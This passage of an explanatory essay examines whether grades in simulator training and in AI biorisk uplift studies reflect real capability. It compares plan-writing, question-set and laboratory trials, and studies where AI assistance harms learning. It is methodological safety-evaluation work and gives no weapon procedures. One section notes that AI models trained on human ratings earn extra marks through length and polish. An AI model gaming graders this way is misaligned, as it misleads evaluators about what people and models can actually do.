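There is some indirect evidence that training can change where pilots look. *Display on Demand Method Increases Time Spent Looking Outside the Cockpit* describes earlier research in which trainees could see flight information only briefly. After training, they spent 60% of their time looking up and 40% looking down, and the researchers concluded that the change could be permanent. Hours of flying on a home computer could presumably also change where people look, by training them to keep their eyes inside the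 cockpit.

That might not always hurt their flying. Macchiarella and colleagues' students learned stalls in a trainer that could not reproduce the sensation of falling, so they had to rely on their eyes. Even so, they later needed about half as many attempts in the aeroplane as the control group. The researchers suggest that the trainer had taught them to pay more attention to their instruments and to scan between the panel and the view outside more efficiently. However, those students had instructors to correct them, which home users usually don't have. An instructor would also worry about whether a student would see another aircraft in time, which the stall results don't measure.

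A proper test would randomly assign beginners to practise on a home simulator or not, then track their eye movements in a real aeroplane. Comparing students who own a simulator with those who don't would be misleading, because keen simulator users probably differ in other ways, and an instructor who expects them to stare at the panel is more likely to notice when they do.

### Animals, patients and surgical simulators

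Surgical researchers rarely measure how much real practice a simulator saves. They usually let trainees practise on the simulator, then rate one operation on an animal or a patient against the work of people without simulator training. This can reveal a bad habit before the trainee has had time to unlearn it, but only if the researchers measure the part of performance that the habit affects.

A German trial with 100 medical students shows why the choice of measure matters. The systematic review *Immersive Extended Reality (I-XR) in Medical and Nursing for Skill Competency* summarises its comparison of 40 students who had practised on box and virtual reality trainers with 20 who had not. All 60 removed a gallbladder from a dead pig. The trained students finished about 24% sooner, made 22% fewer movements and had paths 20% shorter. They also scored slightly higher on two rating scales for the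 quality of the operation, but those differences were not significant.

One would expect roughly this result if the trainers had taught students only to raise their scores, or if students learn economical movement before judgment. The ratings count against the worry that faster students would be rougher, because a group that had started tearing tissue to save time should have scored lower. A rough calculation for one scale gives an interval from about 1 point worse to 2 points better than the untrained students' average of 10.

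The pig-kidney trial described earlier, *Training on a virtual reality laparoscopic simulator improves performance*, showed a similar pattern with far fewer people. The six residents who had trained on the simulator scored higher for efficiency than the six who had not (3.3 against 2.3 on a five-point scale), but they did not operate significantly faster. They also scored higher for tissue handling (3.3 against 2.7), though not significantly. With so few people, the data are compatible with anything from slightly rougher tissue handling to a large improvement.

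The residents were not randomly assigned to groups either. The trained group came from a university hospital, and the other group from a hospital where frequent training was impractical. Before training, five of the six residents in the trained group caused so much bleeding that the software stopped the virtual operation and gave them zero, while five of the six in the other group finished. The trained group seems to have started behind, which makes its later results more impressive. Still, the researchers compared five ratings, and one significant result out of five could be due to chance.

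A newer trial, *Validation of a synthetic lumbar spinal endoscopy simulator* (Kulcheski, Milcent and colleagues, 2026), involved real patients and had much clearer results. It randomly assigned 40 Brazilian medical students to practise on a $90 plastic model of the lower spine or only to watch a video. The practice group had up to an hour with the model, plus a ten-minute warm-up on the day of surgery. Under supervision, all 40 students then guided a camera and a probe inside a patient's back to find a ligament and a joint.

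| Median result with a patient | Practised on the model | Watched a video |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 61 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Interventions by the supervisor | 1 | 4.5 |
| Overall rating out of 25 | 23 | 8 |
| Tissue handling out of 5 | 5 | 3 |

The examiner who rated the recordings did not know which students had practised. The trained students were both faster and gentler, so they did not gain speed by taking less care. But they had practised almost exactly the task that the researchers tested, and it lasted about a minute. The simulator is also a physical model with real instruments and, as described, no automatic score. The trial is therefore good evidence that a simulator can teach skills that carry over to patients, but it provides little evidence about practice scored by a computer.

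For computer simulators, the best evidence from patients is still the 2002 gallbladder trial by Seymour and colleagues. *Artificial Intelligence and Extended Reality in the Training of Vascular Surgeons* reports that residents who had trained in virtual reality made an average of 1.19 errors per operation, compared with 7.38 for those who had not. The untrained residents were also five times as likely to injure the gallbladder or burn the wrong tissue, which are the errors that a simulator that rewarded haste would be expected to cause. The same review describes a 2013 trial by Palter and colleagues, in which residents who had followed a curriculum that included virtual reality did better on their first four gallbladder removals. The curriculum also included other training, so the improvement can't be attributed to the simulator alone.

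Meta-analyses consistently show that simulator training helps on average, although they rely heavily on measures of performance. *Translating behavioral interventions into virtual reality* cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 18 randomised trials in robotic surgery. Virtual reality training raised objective performance scores by about one standard deviation (95% interval 0.40 to 1.69) compared with no extra training, and was about as effective as practice on physical models.

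*Can Virtual Reality Simulation Trainers Provide Transferable Skills in Knee Arthroscopy?* (George, Poomalai and colleagues, 2025) aimed to review complications and clinical outcomes as well as operating time. But the key outcomes it lists include time, path length and a rating scale for surgical skill, and a trainee can practise for two of these. Complications are rare in simple operations under close supervision, so a trial with a few dozen trainees would be unlikely to detect a change in how often they occur.

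Evidence is also mixed on how well surgeons' simulator scores predict their later work. *Effectiveness of Simulation-Based Training in Urology*, a 2025 review, describes one study in which simulator performance predicted how well surgeons joined the bladder to the urethra after robotic prostate removal. In another, it had no significant correlation with how well they removed kidneys from pigs. Even if simulator practice helps nearly all surgeons, their scores may not show who is ready to operate.

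### Why experiments rarely show harm

In 1989 the psychologists Singley and Anderson wrote that people often tell stories about negative transfer but that "convincing experimental evidence is rare". Pennings and colleagues quote this and a similar remark made by Woltz and colleagues in 2000, and their own search found little to change that conclusion. The evidence may be rare because simulators seldom cause negative transfer, or because few researchers run the experiments that would detect it.

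The results above favour the first explanation for ordinary tasks. If flight trainers often taught beginners seriously wrong habits, at least one of the 34 tasks at Embry-Riddle should probably have shown a significant loss, and none did. Where surgical trials measured tissue handling or errors, the trained group did better or about the same, and the students who practised alone before operating on live pigs were no slower than those with instructors. This isn't surprising, because designers copy the real task as closely as is practical, so most of what a trainee learns should fit it.

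But students can do better than people with no training and still be held back by a flaw in the simulator. Suppose that untrained students need ten attempts to land properly, students from a flawed simulator need six, and students from a corrected version of the same simulator would need four. Transfer is positive, yet each student needs two more attempts because of the flaw. Comparing the flawed simulator with no simulator can't reveal this, even with separate results for every task. The researcher has to compare two versions of the simulator. The landing experiments could detect harm from added visual guidance because they compared versions with and without it.

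Most experiments are also too small to detect a moderate loss. In the invented example, training in the simulator added one hour to the landing practice students needed. If students' landing hours had a standard deviation of two hours, an experiment with 20 students in each group would detect that loss only about a third of the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 64 students in each group.

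Testing people in a second simulator can also miss simulator-specific habits, because the two simulators may share a flaw. If both respond too slowly to the controls, a pilot who has learned to push too hard will still do well on the test. Of the 26 aeroplane transfer studies since 2004 that Neal and colleagues reviewed, 16 used a second simulator, which is much cheaper and safer, and only ten tested people in an aircraft.

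The suspected habits in aviation would also be hard to catch in an ordinary flight test. A pilot who overuses the rudder in wake turbulence, or abandons a takeoff at high speed because of a burst tyre, may fly thousands of hours without meeting the situation in which the habit is dangerous. Researchers can't create those situations in a real aircraft because the pilots might crash. Airlines could at least look for warning signs in their own records, but they seldom measure the effects of training. The experts say one reason is that regulators require much of it anyway.

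The fact that few experiments show harm is therefore fairly good evidence that simulators seldom make people worse at the routine tasks they practise. It is weak evidence about rare emergencies, which almost nobody has studied, and about flaws that only make a useful simulator less useful.

An experiment to find such harm would test a specific suspicion. For example, American Airlines could have trained one group of pilots on its wake turbulence exercise with the controls disconnected and another with the controls working normally. Both groups could then have flown into a surprise wake in a simulator that responded like the real A300, while researchers counted how often each pilot pushed the rudder to its limit and how often they reversed it.

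## How AI uplift studies grade their participants

Unlike much simulator research, uplift studies include a comparison without AI help. A surgeon eventually has to drill without the simulator's green highlighting, but someone who uses AI to attempt something dangerous can keep using it throughout. Participants who rely heavily on the AI are therefore not cheating, and their grade is misleading only if they and the AI together could not do the real task.

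These studies mostly test whether an AI model would help a malicious beginner enough to justify extra safeguards. The model's own test scores can't show this, since a beginner may ask the wrong questions or misapply the answers. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop weapons. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven AI developers and lists such a trial only for Anthropic.

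### How a study runs

The eight-week laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* shows the procedure in the most detail. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, recruited novices around Boston and accepted only people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were from the biological sciences. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

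Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They got goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The control group's laptops blocked AI tools, and neither group could use email or messaging to get outside help. Four control participants admitted to using AI occasionally anyway, but excluding them did not change any conclusions.

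Participants knew which group they were in, but the staff who tested their samples did not. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from both groups before testing. Blinding the staff in this way prevents favouritism but doesn't ensure that the test measures the right thing.

How participants are paid affects their incentive to chase a grade. Active Site paid by the hour, plus a bonus for completing the protocol, which may have meant staying to the end rather than succeeding. In the computer-based study *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, participants earned $28 or $50 an hour. The researchers say most participants on the written tasks had little incentive to cheat because their pay did not depend on performance. They also had less incentive to persist than a determined attacker would.

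For safety, researchers replace dangerous work with harmless tasks that need similar skills. They have graded participants on their answers to set questions, their written plans, the laboratory steps they completed and the physical results they produced.

### Answers to question sets

Most of the questions in the computer-based study went to ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology. They alternated between working with AI and without it, so each person served as their own comparison. Another 47 people, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, each typically did one longer coding or design task, with or without AI.

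Many of the questions listed four to ten statements. Participants got credit only if they picked every true statement and no false ones, so guessing earned little. On a test about troubleshooting virus experiments, participants scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. Experts who could use the internet but not AI scored 22.2%.

The study reports that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate across all the tasks, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The researchers label the interval an odds ratio, so the 4.16 is probably one too. They report accuracy of about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, which is still a large improvement but a ratio of about 3.4.

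The obvious way to earn credit without understanding anything is to copy the AI's answer. About 80% of the participants with AI asked it for direct answers to key questions, although 83% also tried to verify what it told them. The AI usually did better alone than novices did with its help. On a set of molecular biology questions, AI models averaged 49.2%, while novices using AI scored 25.3%. A participant who copied the AI's reply to every question would probably have scored higher than most of those who tried to contribute.

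Copying the AI's answers could also work in real life, as long as they are right. But in a question set, experts have already written the questions in the correct technical language. A beginner on a real project has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out what to ask and judge whether the reply makes sense, and a score on set questions doesn't measure any of these abilities.

Participants can also look up the answers. A few found questions from two of the question sets online. The researchers stopped collecting data early for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many subjects. For the other set, they asked participants not to look at the answers and trusted them to comply. Humanity's Last Exam was the main exception to the rule that AI did better alone. Novices with AI scored 27.8% on it, and the best model alone scored 21.1%. The researchers attribute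 the higher score to the interaction between people and AI, but leaked answers may have helped.

Question sets also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that AI systems had rapidly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests in this area. Once the AI gets nearly everything right, such a test mainly measures whether its user copied the answers faithfully.

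### Written plans

Writing a plan takes more than answering a set of questions, because the writer has to decide what the steps are. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on how the company tested the model, describes a trial with groups of 8 to 10 people. They had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups could also use a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric, a list of points that a good plan should cover.

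The control group averaged 25%. People using Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, which Anthropic reports as 2.53 times the control score, and those using the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had earlier reached 1.53 times control under an updated version of the rubric.

Every participant's plan also contained critical failures, presumably mistakes serious enough to stop it from working. Like the composite scores on surgical simulators, a rubric total can hide a fatal error in one step when most of the others get good marks.

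Anthropic decided in advance that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. With the control group at 25%, even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of 4, so no model could have reached 5 in this trial. Anthropic gives the average scores as 63% ± 13% for the group using Claude Opus 4 and 25% ± 13% for the control group. If those are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.7 to 3.7. Anthropic judged the result too close to its limit to rule out the need for stricter safeguards, which seems right.

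A participant could get a high grade for a written plan by asking the AI to draft every section and then joining the sections. The plan might list suitable equipment, put the steps in a sensible order and include the right warnings, even if the participant had never worked in a laboratory and could not recognise a failed step. An expert grader would catch factual mistakes in the plan but could learn very little from it about what the participant can do.

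Some errors are also hard to see in a written plan. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version of the study in which volunteers could talk to ChatGPT and show it their equipment. ChatGPT frequently told them to press a red button that the machine did not have. A volunteer at the machine would notice the mistake immediately, but someone grading a written plan would have to know that particular machine to catch it.

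The appearance of an answer may also affect its grade. In the computer-based study, answers written with AI were about 38 words longer on average and more often set out as numbered steps, but slightly less clear. This could raise the marks for a plan if graders mistake length and tidy structure for competence, though it could hardly affect multiple-choice scores.

Larger studies of written plans have not always found a benefit. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested an unreleased model for Amazon with 527 non-experts, who wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some wrote with AI, some wrote without it, and others wrote without it and then revised their plan with AI the next day. At least four experts rated each plan without knowing whether AI had contributed.

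The researchers called an improvement material only if it was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, was at least a tenth of the rating scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The biological plans showed no material improvement, even though experts judged the AI's instructions expert-level in 19% of the biological cases they rated.

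The stricter standard is unlikely to explain why the Amazon study found no uplift in biology while Anthropic's trial found a large one. In Anthropic's trial, Claude Opus 4 raised scores by 38 points out of 100. The Amazon study compared 49 new biological plans written with AI to 90 written without it, and would almost certainly have detected a similar rise. The two studies used different models, tasks and rating scales, any of which could explain the difference. The Amazon graders also didn't know which plans were written with AI, while Anthropic doesn't say in its description of the trial whether Deloitte's graders knew.

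Gupta and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise by the research organisation RAND, in which 15 teams planned biological attacks. RAND found no significant difference between teams with and without AI, but the exercise used models from the summer of 2023.

In one long virology task in the computer-based study, participants spent up to 13 hours on a series of design problems. Those with AI scored 53.4% and those without it 58.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed the hardest part, finding the right source. If so, some of the benefit of AI on other written tasks may come from finding information quickly. But the result is shaky because the researchers accidentally left a required part out of the participants' instructions and had to drop three of the ten marking criteria for the final section.

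Anthropic's later trials also report the number of critical failures in participants' work. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the 2026 system card for the company's model Mythos Preview, people using that model in a virology trial averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Counting critical failures is similar to setting error limits in proficiency-based surgical training, but it is still a way of grading a document.

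### Completed laboratory steps

Laboratory studies can give credit for each stage of an experiment, which helps when few people finish. Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no experience in laboratory biology. Over three days, each tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five had only the internet.

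On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed every step, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. The researchers judged success mainly by whether the bacteria had grown overnight. They then tested the final samples for the protein itself and found it in three of the four samples from the AI group and two of the three from the control group.

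One person in each group had therefore passed every step without a confirmed product. Participants received credit for living bacteria, whether or not the bacteria had made the protein. These two people may have made a mistake that the step checks could not detect, or lost the protein while preparing the sample.

The study is too small to show much about AI, since each person accounts for 20 percentage points of a group's result. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so some passes may reflect the experts' knowledge. The researchers concluded that the task was too easy to separate the groups well. Anthropic had the same problem in a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight people. All of them, including those who worked without AI, did surprisingly well on basic tasks, and the company saw no evidence of uplift.

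Active Site divided its four main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the comparison group on 21 of them. These results are not independent evidence that AI helped, because participants have to start a task to reach its later steps, and a group that starts more often will tend to stay ahead. In a statistical model of how far participants got, the estimated probability that AI had helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

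On a task that involved assembling pieces of DNA, the AI group requested materials earlier than the control group but requested the correct ones at a similar rate. The AI had often suggested the wrong materials. Grading participants on whether they submitted a request would have rewarded the AI group only for being faster.

### Finished physical results

A grade based on a finished product is the hardest kind to earn by writing well. Active Site's main measure was the share of participants who completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

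Results were better for growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance in a one-sided test for a benefit (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of the AI group and 62.5% of the control group succeeded (p = 0.025). Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI would multiply success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

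Even a physical result can depend heavily on luck. The trial allowed unlimited attempts, and a participant with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. That participant could earn the same pass as someone who succeeds reliably. Active Site reduced the role of luck in the cell-growing task by requiring three successful rounds in a row. A lucky pass may still indicate a real danger if an attacker needs to succeed only once.

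The tests were themselves proxies. For the virus task, the researchers measured how many copies of the virus's genetic material a sample contained, which doesn't show whether the virus worked. They also lowered the pass mark to a fifth of the original because they had not given participants enough material to reach it. They did this before they knew which participants had used AI, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour either group. But the number of participants counted as able to produce a virus still depends on the pass mark.

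The trial also left out much of what a real project would require. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and let participants do the stages separately instead of carrying their own product from one to the next. Someone who passed all three core tasks had not shown that they could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project alone.

### Why the written effects look larger

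| Trial | What the grade measures | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan writing, Claude Opus 4 | Average rubric score | 25% | 63% | 2.5 |
| Computer-based biology | Overall accuracy | About 5% | Just over 17% | About 3.4 |
| Los Alamos pilot | Completed every step | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1.3 |
| Los Alamos pilot | Confirmed product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.5 |
| Eight-week laboratory trial | Grew cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
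| Eight-week laboratory trial | Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

AI may help people write about biology much more than it helps them do biology, but the ratios exaggerate the evidence for this. When 55.3% of the control group succeeds, the ratio can't exceed 1.8, even if everyone with AI succeeds, whereas it could reach 20 when the control group scores 5%.

Low statistical power explains much of the uncertainty in the laboratory results. Active Site designed its trial assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. So few participants did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The interval for a typical laboratory task reaches 2.62, just above the 2.53 that Anthropic reported for plans. The two trials are therefore compatible with similar effects, although they measured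 different things.

Differences between models can't explain the gap between the computer-based study and the eight-week trial, because participants in both could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, though only 11% of those in the computer-based study used Claude Opus 4. Models may matter more in comparisons with the Los Alamos pilot, which used the older ChatGPT o1. All of these models are now well behind the best available. According to *RSP Evaluations*, Mythos Preview working alone scored 57.4% on the virus troubleshooting test where AI-assisted novices scored 27.7%.

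Another popular explanation, that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill people can't easily learn from text, doesn't fit the results of the eight-week trial very well. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult because it relies on careful handling and a trained eye, yet more than half of the control group managed it, and AI seemed to help most there. AI helped least with assembling DNA, where participants struggled to get correct sequences and materials from it, which is largely a problem of knowledge. In the explanation's favor, participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show what to do.

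Beginners may also be bad at getting help from AI. In the eight-week trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the AI, though people who used the AI more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. In the computer-based study, novices usually did worse than the AI alone. If the problem is how people use AI, better user training or simpler tools could increase uplift without improving the models.

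The remaining explanation is that written grades are poor proxies for laboratory ability. A plan or an answer gets credit for knowledge that the AI supplies, while a laboratory result also requires the participant to apply it. This probably accounts for part of the gap, but none of these trials tested it directly. Researchers could test it by asking each participant to write a plan for a harmless experiment, grading the plan blind, and then having the participant carry it out. If people with highly rated plans often failed in the laboratory, the grades would be poor evidence of what participants could do there.

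### What the standards say about proxy tasks

Two recent sets of recommendations address this problem, one through reporting and the other through study design. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for how AI developers report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The main standard covers question sets and similar tests of the AI itself, and an appendix gives preliminary guidance on human uplift studies. The standard measures how clearly a developer reports a test, not how good the test is.

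The standard still makes weak proxies easier to spot, because developers who follow it explain which threat a test is relevant to, which results would confirm or rule out a dangerous capability, who graded the answers and how well the graders agreed. Anthropic's description of its 2025 plan-writing trial does fairly well on the first points. It names the threat, gives thresholds for both confirming and ruling out the capability, and describes text-based trials as "substantially weaker proxies for real-world scenarios". But it gives no figure for agreement between graders. McCaslin and colleagues cite the trial as an example of a valuable test that may be less useful if outsiders can't examine the method.

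*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) addresses uplift studies directly and offers 33 guidelines. It warns researchers against narrow proxies that are easy to score but don't match the capability they care about. It also explains how both of the failures Messick described can occur with AI. A test may cover only the part of a job that AI makes easier, or AI may raise scores through fluent or wordy text. In either case, higher scores aren't credible evidence that people became more capable.

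The guidelines also recommend a strict threshold of p = 0.005 for new claims about what AI causes. Judging by its interval, the overall result of the computer-based study would pass easily. The cell-growing result would not, even among participants who attended nearly every session. But a strict threshold protects only against chance, and a set of biology questions doesn't test laboratory skill, however small the p-value.

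## When a grade overstates or hides the help AI gives

Even when chance can't explain a difference in grades, false passes by people who lack the capability being tested can exaggerate or hide the help an AI model gives.

### How false passes distort the comparison

Suppose that a share c of a group is truly capable, meaning that they could do the real task with the tools they would really have, including any AI. Capable people pass at a rate s, and everyone else passes at the false-pass rate f. In a group of 1,000 with c = 10%, s = 90% and f = 5%, 90 of the 100 capable people pass and so do 45 of the other 900, which gives a pass rate of 13.5%. In general:

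observed pass rate = sc + f(1 − c)

Two invented studies, both with s = 90%, show how this affects a comparison.

| Invented example | Truly capable | False-pass rate | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, without AI | 10% | 5% | 13.5% |
| Study 1, with AI | 10% | 25% | 31.5% |
| Study 2, without AI | 10% | 25% | 31.5% |
| Study 2, with AI | 20% | 25% | 38.0% |

In Study 1, AI raises the pass rate 2.3-fold without making anyone more capable, because it helps people hand in work that looks better than it is. In Study 2, AI doubles the number of capable people, but the pass rate rises only 1.2-fold because the grader passes a quarter of the incapable people in both groups. Recruiting more participants would make both estimates more precise but would not correct the error in either.

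If s and f are the same in both groups, the gap between the pass rates is (s − f) times the true gap. In Study 2, that is 65% of 10 points, or 6.5 points. A lenient grader therefore shrinks a real difference, and a false difference can appear only if AI changes s or f. Changes in f matter far more than changes in s when few people are capable. If c is 10%, one extra point of f adds 0.9 points to the pass rate, while one extra point of s adds 0.1.

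Researchers who knew s and f could work backwards to the true share:

c = (observed pass rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

They would need a good estimate of f, though. If the researchers in Study 2 assumed f was 20% when it was really 25%, they would conclude that 16.4% of one group and 25.7% of the other were capable, which is a 1.6-fold uplift instead of the real doubling.

The Los Alamos pilot is a small real example. One person in each group passed every step without a confirmed protein, so the step grades made the AI group's lead look smaller than the protein results did, as in Study 2. The pilot had ten people, so it only illustrates the arithmetic. Romero-Severson and colleagues also report the control group inconsistently, describing two people finishing but giving the total as three.

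### Learning what the grader rewards

Simulator trainees can learn what raises their score, because the machine scores every run and they can try again. Uplift participants usually have few such chances, and someone with one attempt and no score can't learn by trial and error what the grader rewards. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, participants submitted a best guess and a confidence rating every half hour, but the researchers who collected the data had no answer keys for most of the tests, so they couldn't have told participants how they were doing on those.

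The eight-week trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* allowed unlimited attempts. In the DNA task, participants could submit up to four samples a day for each of the two target molecules and got the sequences back within 24 hours. But the feedback only showed them how their DNA differed from the target, and the obvious way to improve the result was to assemble the DNA correctly. Frequent feedback does little harm when the measure is this close to the capability being tested.

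An AI model may already have learned what graders like. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, often through a reward model, a program that learns to predict those ratings. The computer-based study cites 2023 work by Singhal and colleagues, who found that much of the measured gain from this kind of training came from longer answers. The model has had something like a trainee's long practice with a running score, even if the participant has not. A participant who asks an honest question and pastes in the reply could therefore exploit the score without meaning to, by earning extra marks for length and polish.

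Participants in the computer-based study often handed in text that the AI had written. Their answers contained more connecting words such as "therefore" and fewer technical terms than answers from people without AI, and sounded confident more often.

The study also cites Saito and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 preferred longer answers more strongly than people did, so the problem may be worse when an AI does the grading. Neither finding shows that a biologist marking a plan against a rubric gives extra credit for length. Researchers could easily test this by giving graders two versions of the same plan, one padded with true but useless sentences.

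### Performance with AI and skill without it

In schools and in programming, researchers have let people work with AI and then tested them without it. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high school students mathematics problems to practise. Some students used a standard chatbot based on GPT-4, others used a tutoring version that gave hints without revealing the answer, and a control group had no AI. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the trial took place in about 50 classrooms at a school in Turkey in late 2023, over four 90-minute sessions.

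| Compared with students who had no AI | Practice, with AI | Later test, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Tutoring version | 127% better | About the same |

The tutoring version resembles Study 1 if the capability we care about is doing mathematics alone. Students' practice results more than doubled, but they ended up no better at working alone than classmates who had never used AI. The standard chatbot left students worse at it than those classmates, which fits the guidance hypothesis.

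Students with the standard chatbot often just asked it for the answer, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. The chatbot was right only about half the time, PsyPost reports, so some students may also have learned wrong methods. A newer model would make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but that might make copying more tempting.

Adults learning a professional skill showed a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study done at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could use an AI assistant that could write complete, correct code for both. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

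All 26 people with AI finished the second task, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time. A grader who looked only at completion would have put the AI group ahead, 100% to 85%. But the AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.01), and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Anthropic reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without, a gap of 17 percentage points, though 4.15 out of 27 is only about 15%. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them alone.

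The researchers also watched the screen recordings. Four people had the AI write all their code, and they averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others also had the AI write their code but then asked it questions until they understood the code, and they averaged 86%. The two groups worked in nearly the same way until the questions began, so nobody could have used the submitted programs to tell them apart. Six people are too few to show that asking questions caused the difference, especially as they chose their own approach and may have differed in ability or interest.

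*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) makes the same argument about 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests. Two programmers can produce the same work even if one uses AI to avoid practice and the other uses it to practise better. The results are consistent with the idea that contests banning AI screen out the first kind of programmer but not the second, but the data are observational.

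*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's results on logic puzzles with AI overestimated how well they later did alone. Those who had asked for AI help solved 3.42 items a minute once the help was removed, compared with 3.86 for those who had never asked. Participants chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may simply have asked more often.

### When unaided skill is the wrong test

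A teacher wants to know what students can do alone, and an employer may want programmers who can catch the AI's mistakes. Someone planning to misuse AI would keep using it. If the Trio tasks had represented dangerous work, the AI group would have seemed less of a threat going by the quiz, even though everyone in it had completed the tasks.

Unaided skill still matters in two situations. A developer might cut off a suspicious user's access, although it can't do this with a model that people have downloaded. The AI might also make a mistake that only the user can notice, and the Trio quiz suggests that people who lean on AI get less practice at finding errors. A better test for the second situation is to leave the AI on and introduce a problem. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest limiting the time, leaving out some materials or mislabelling samples. They propose these changes to make tasks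 harder for people without AI, but the changes would also show whether a person and an AI can recover together when a plan goes wrong.

Measuring what people can do without AI is also getting harder. *Cyborg evals*, a forum post, quotes a February 2026 update from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Between 30% and 50% of the developers METR surveyed were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. If these are the tasks on which AI helps most, a study of the remaining tasks will understate its benefit, even if every grade is correct.

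The post proposes comparing people who use current AI with people who use the next generation. This would show how much a new model adds, which would help a company decide whether to release it. But if each of five new models raised success rates 1.3-fold, the total increase would be 3.7-fold, even though no single comparison would look alarming. McCaslin and colleagues warn of a similar "ratcheting" effect when developers judge a model's test scores only against those of other models.

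### Cheating and pay

The clearest cases of participants breaking the rules come from the pilots for the Trio study. In the first pilot, which had 39 participants, 35% of the group without AI used it anyway. The researchers could see them copying the instructions and pasting in results. In the second, which had 107 participants, about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment platform that allowed screen recording, and saw no more rule-breaking.

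Recordings from the third pilot showed some participants scrolling back and forth through the quiz to work out answers from code in other questions, which is closer to what a simulator trainee might do. They could raise their scores this way without knowing anything about Trio. The researchers fixed this by splitting the quiz across several pages so that no page contained clues to its own answers.

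Secret AI use in the control group makes uplift look smaller than it is. Suppose that 10% of people pass without AI and 30% pass with it. If 35% of the control group secretly use AI, and it helps them just as much, 17% of that group will pass, and a threefold uplift will look like a 1.8-fold one. The eight-week laboratory trial was much better protected against this, because participants worked on site with AI tools blocked. The computer-based study logged everything that participants asked its own AI tools, but the researchers couldn't rule out that participants also used others.

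These were all breaches of the rules or flaws in a quiz. None shows a participant in a misuse study writing a plan to please the study's graders, which would not be easy to spot. The computer-based study analysed 28 features of what participants wrote, including confusion, requests for direct answers and attempts to check the AI's work, but none covered attempts to guess what the grader wanted.

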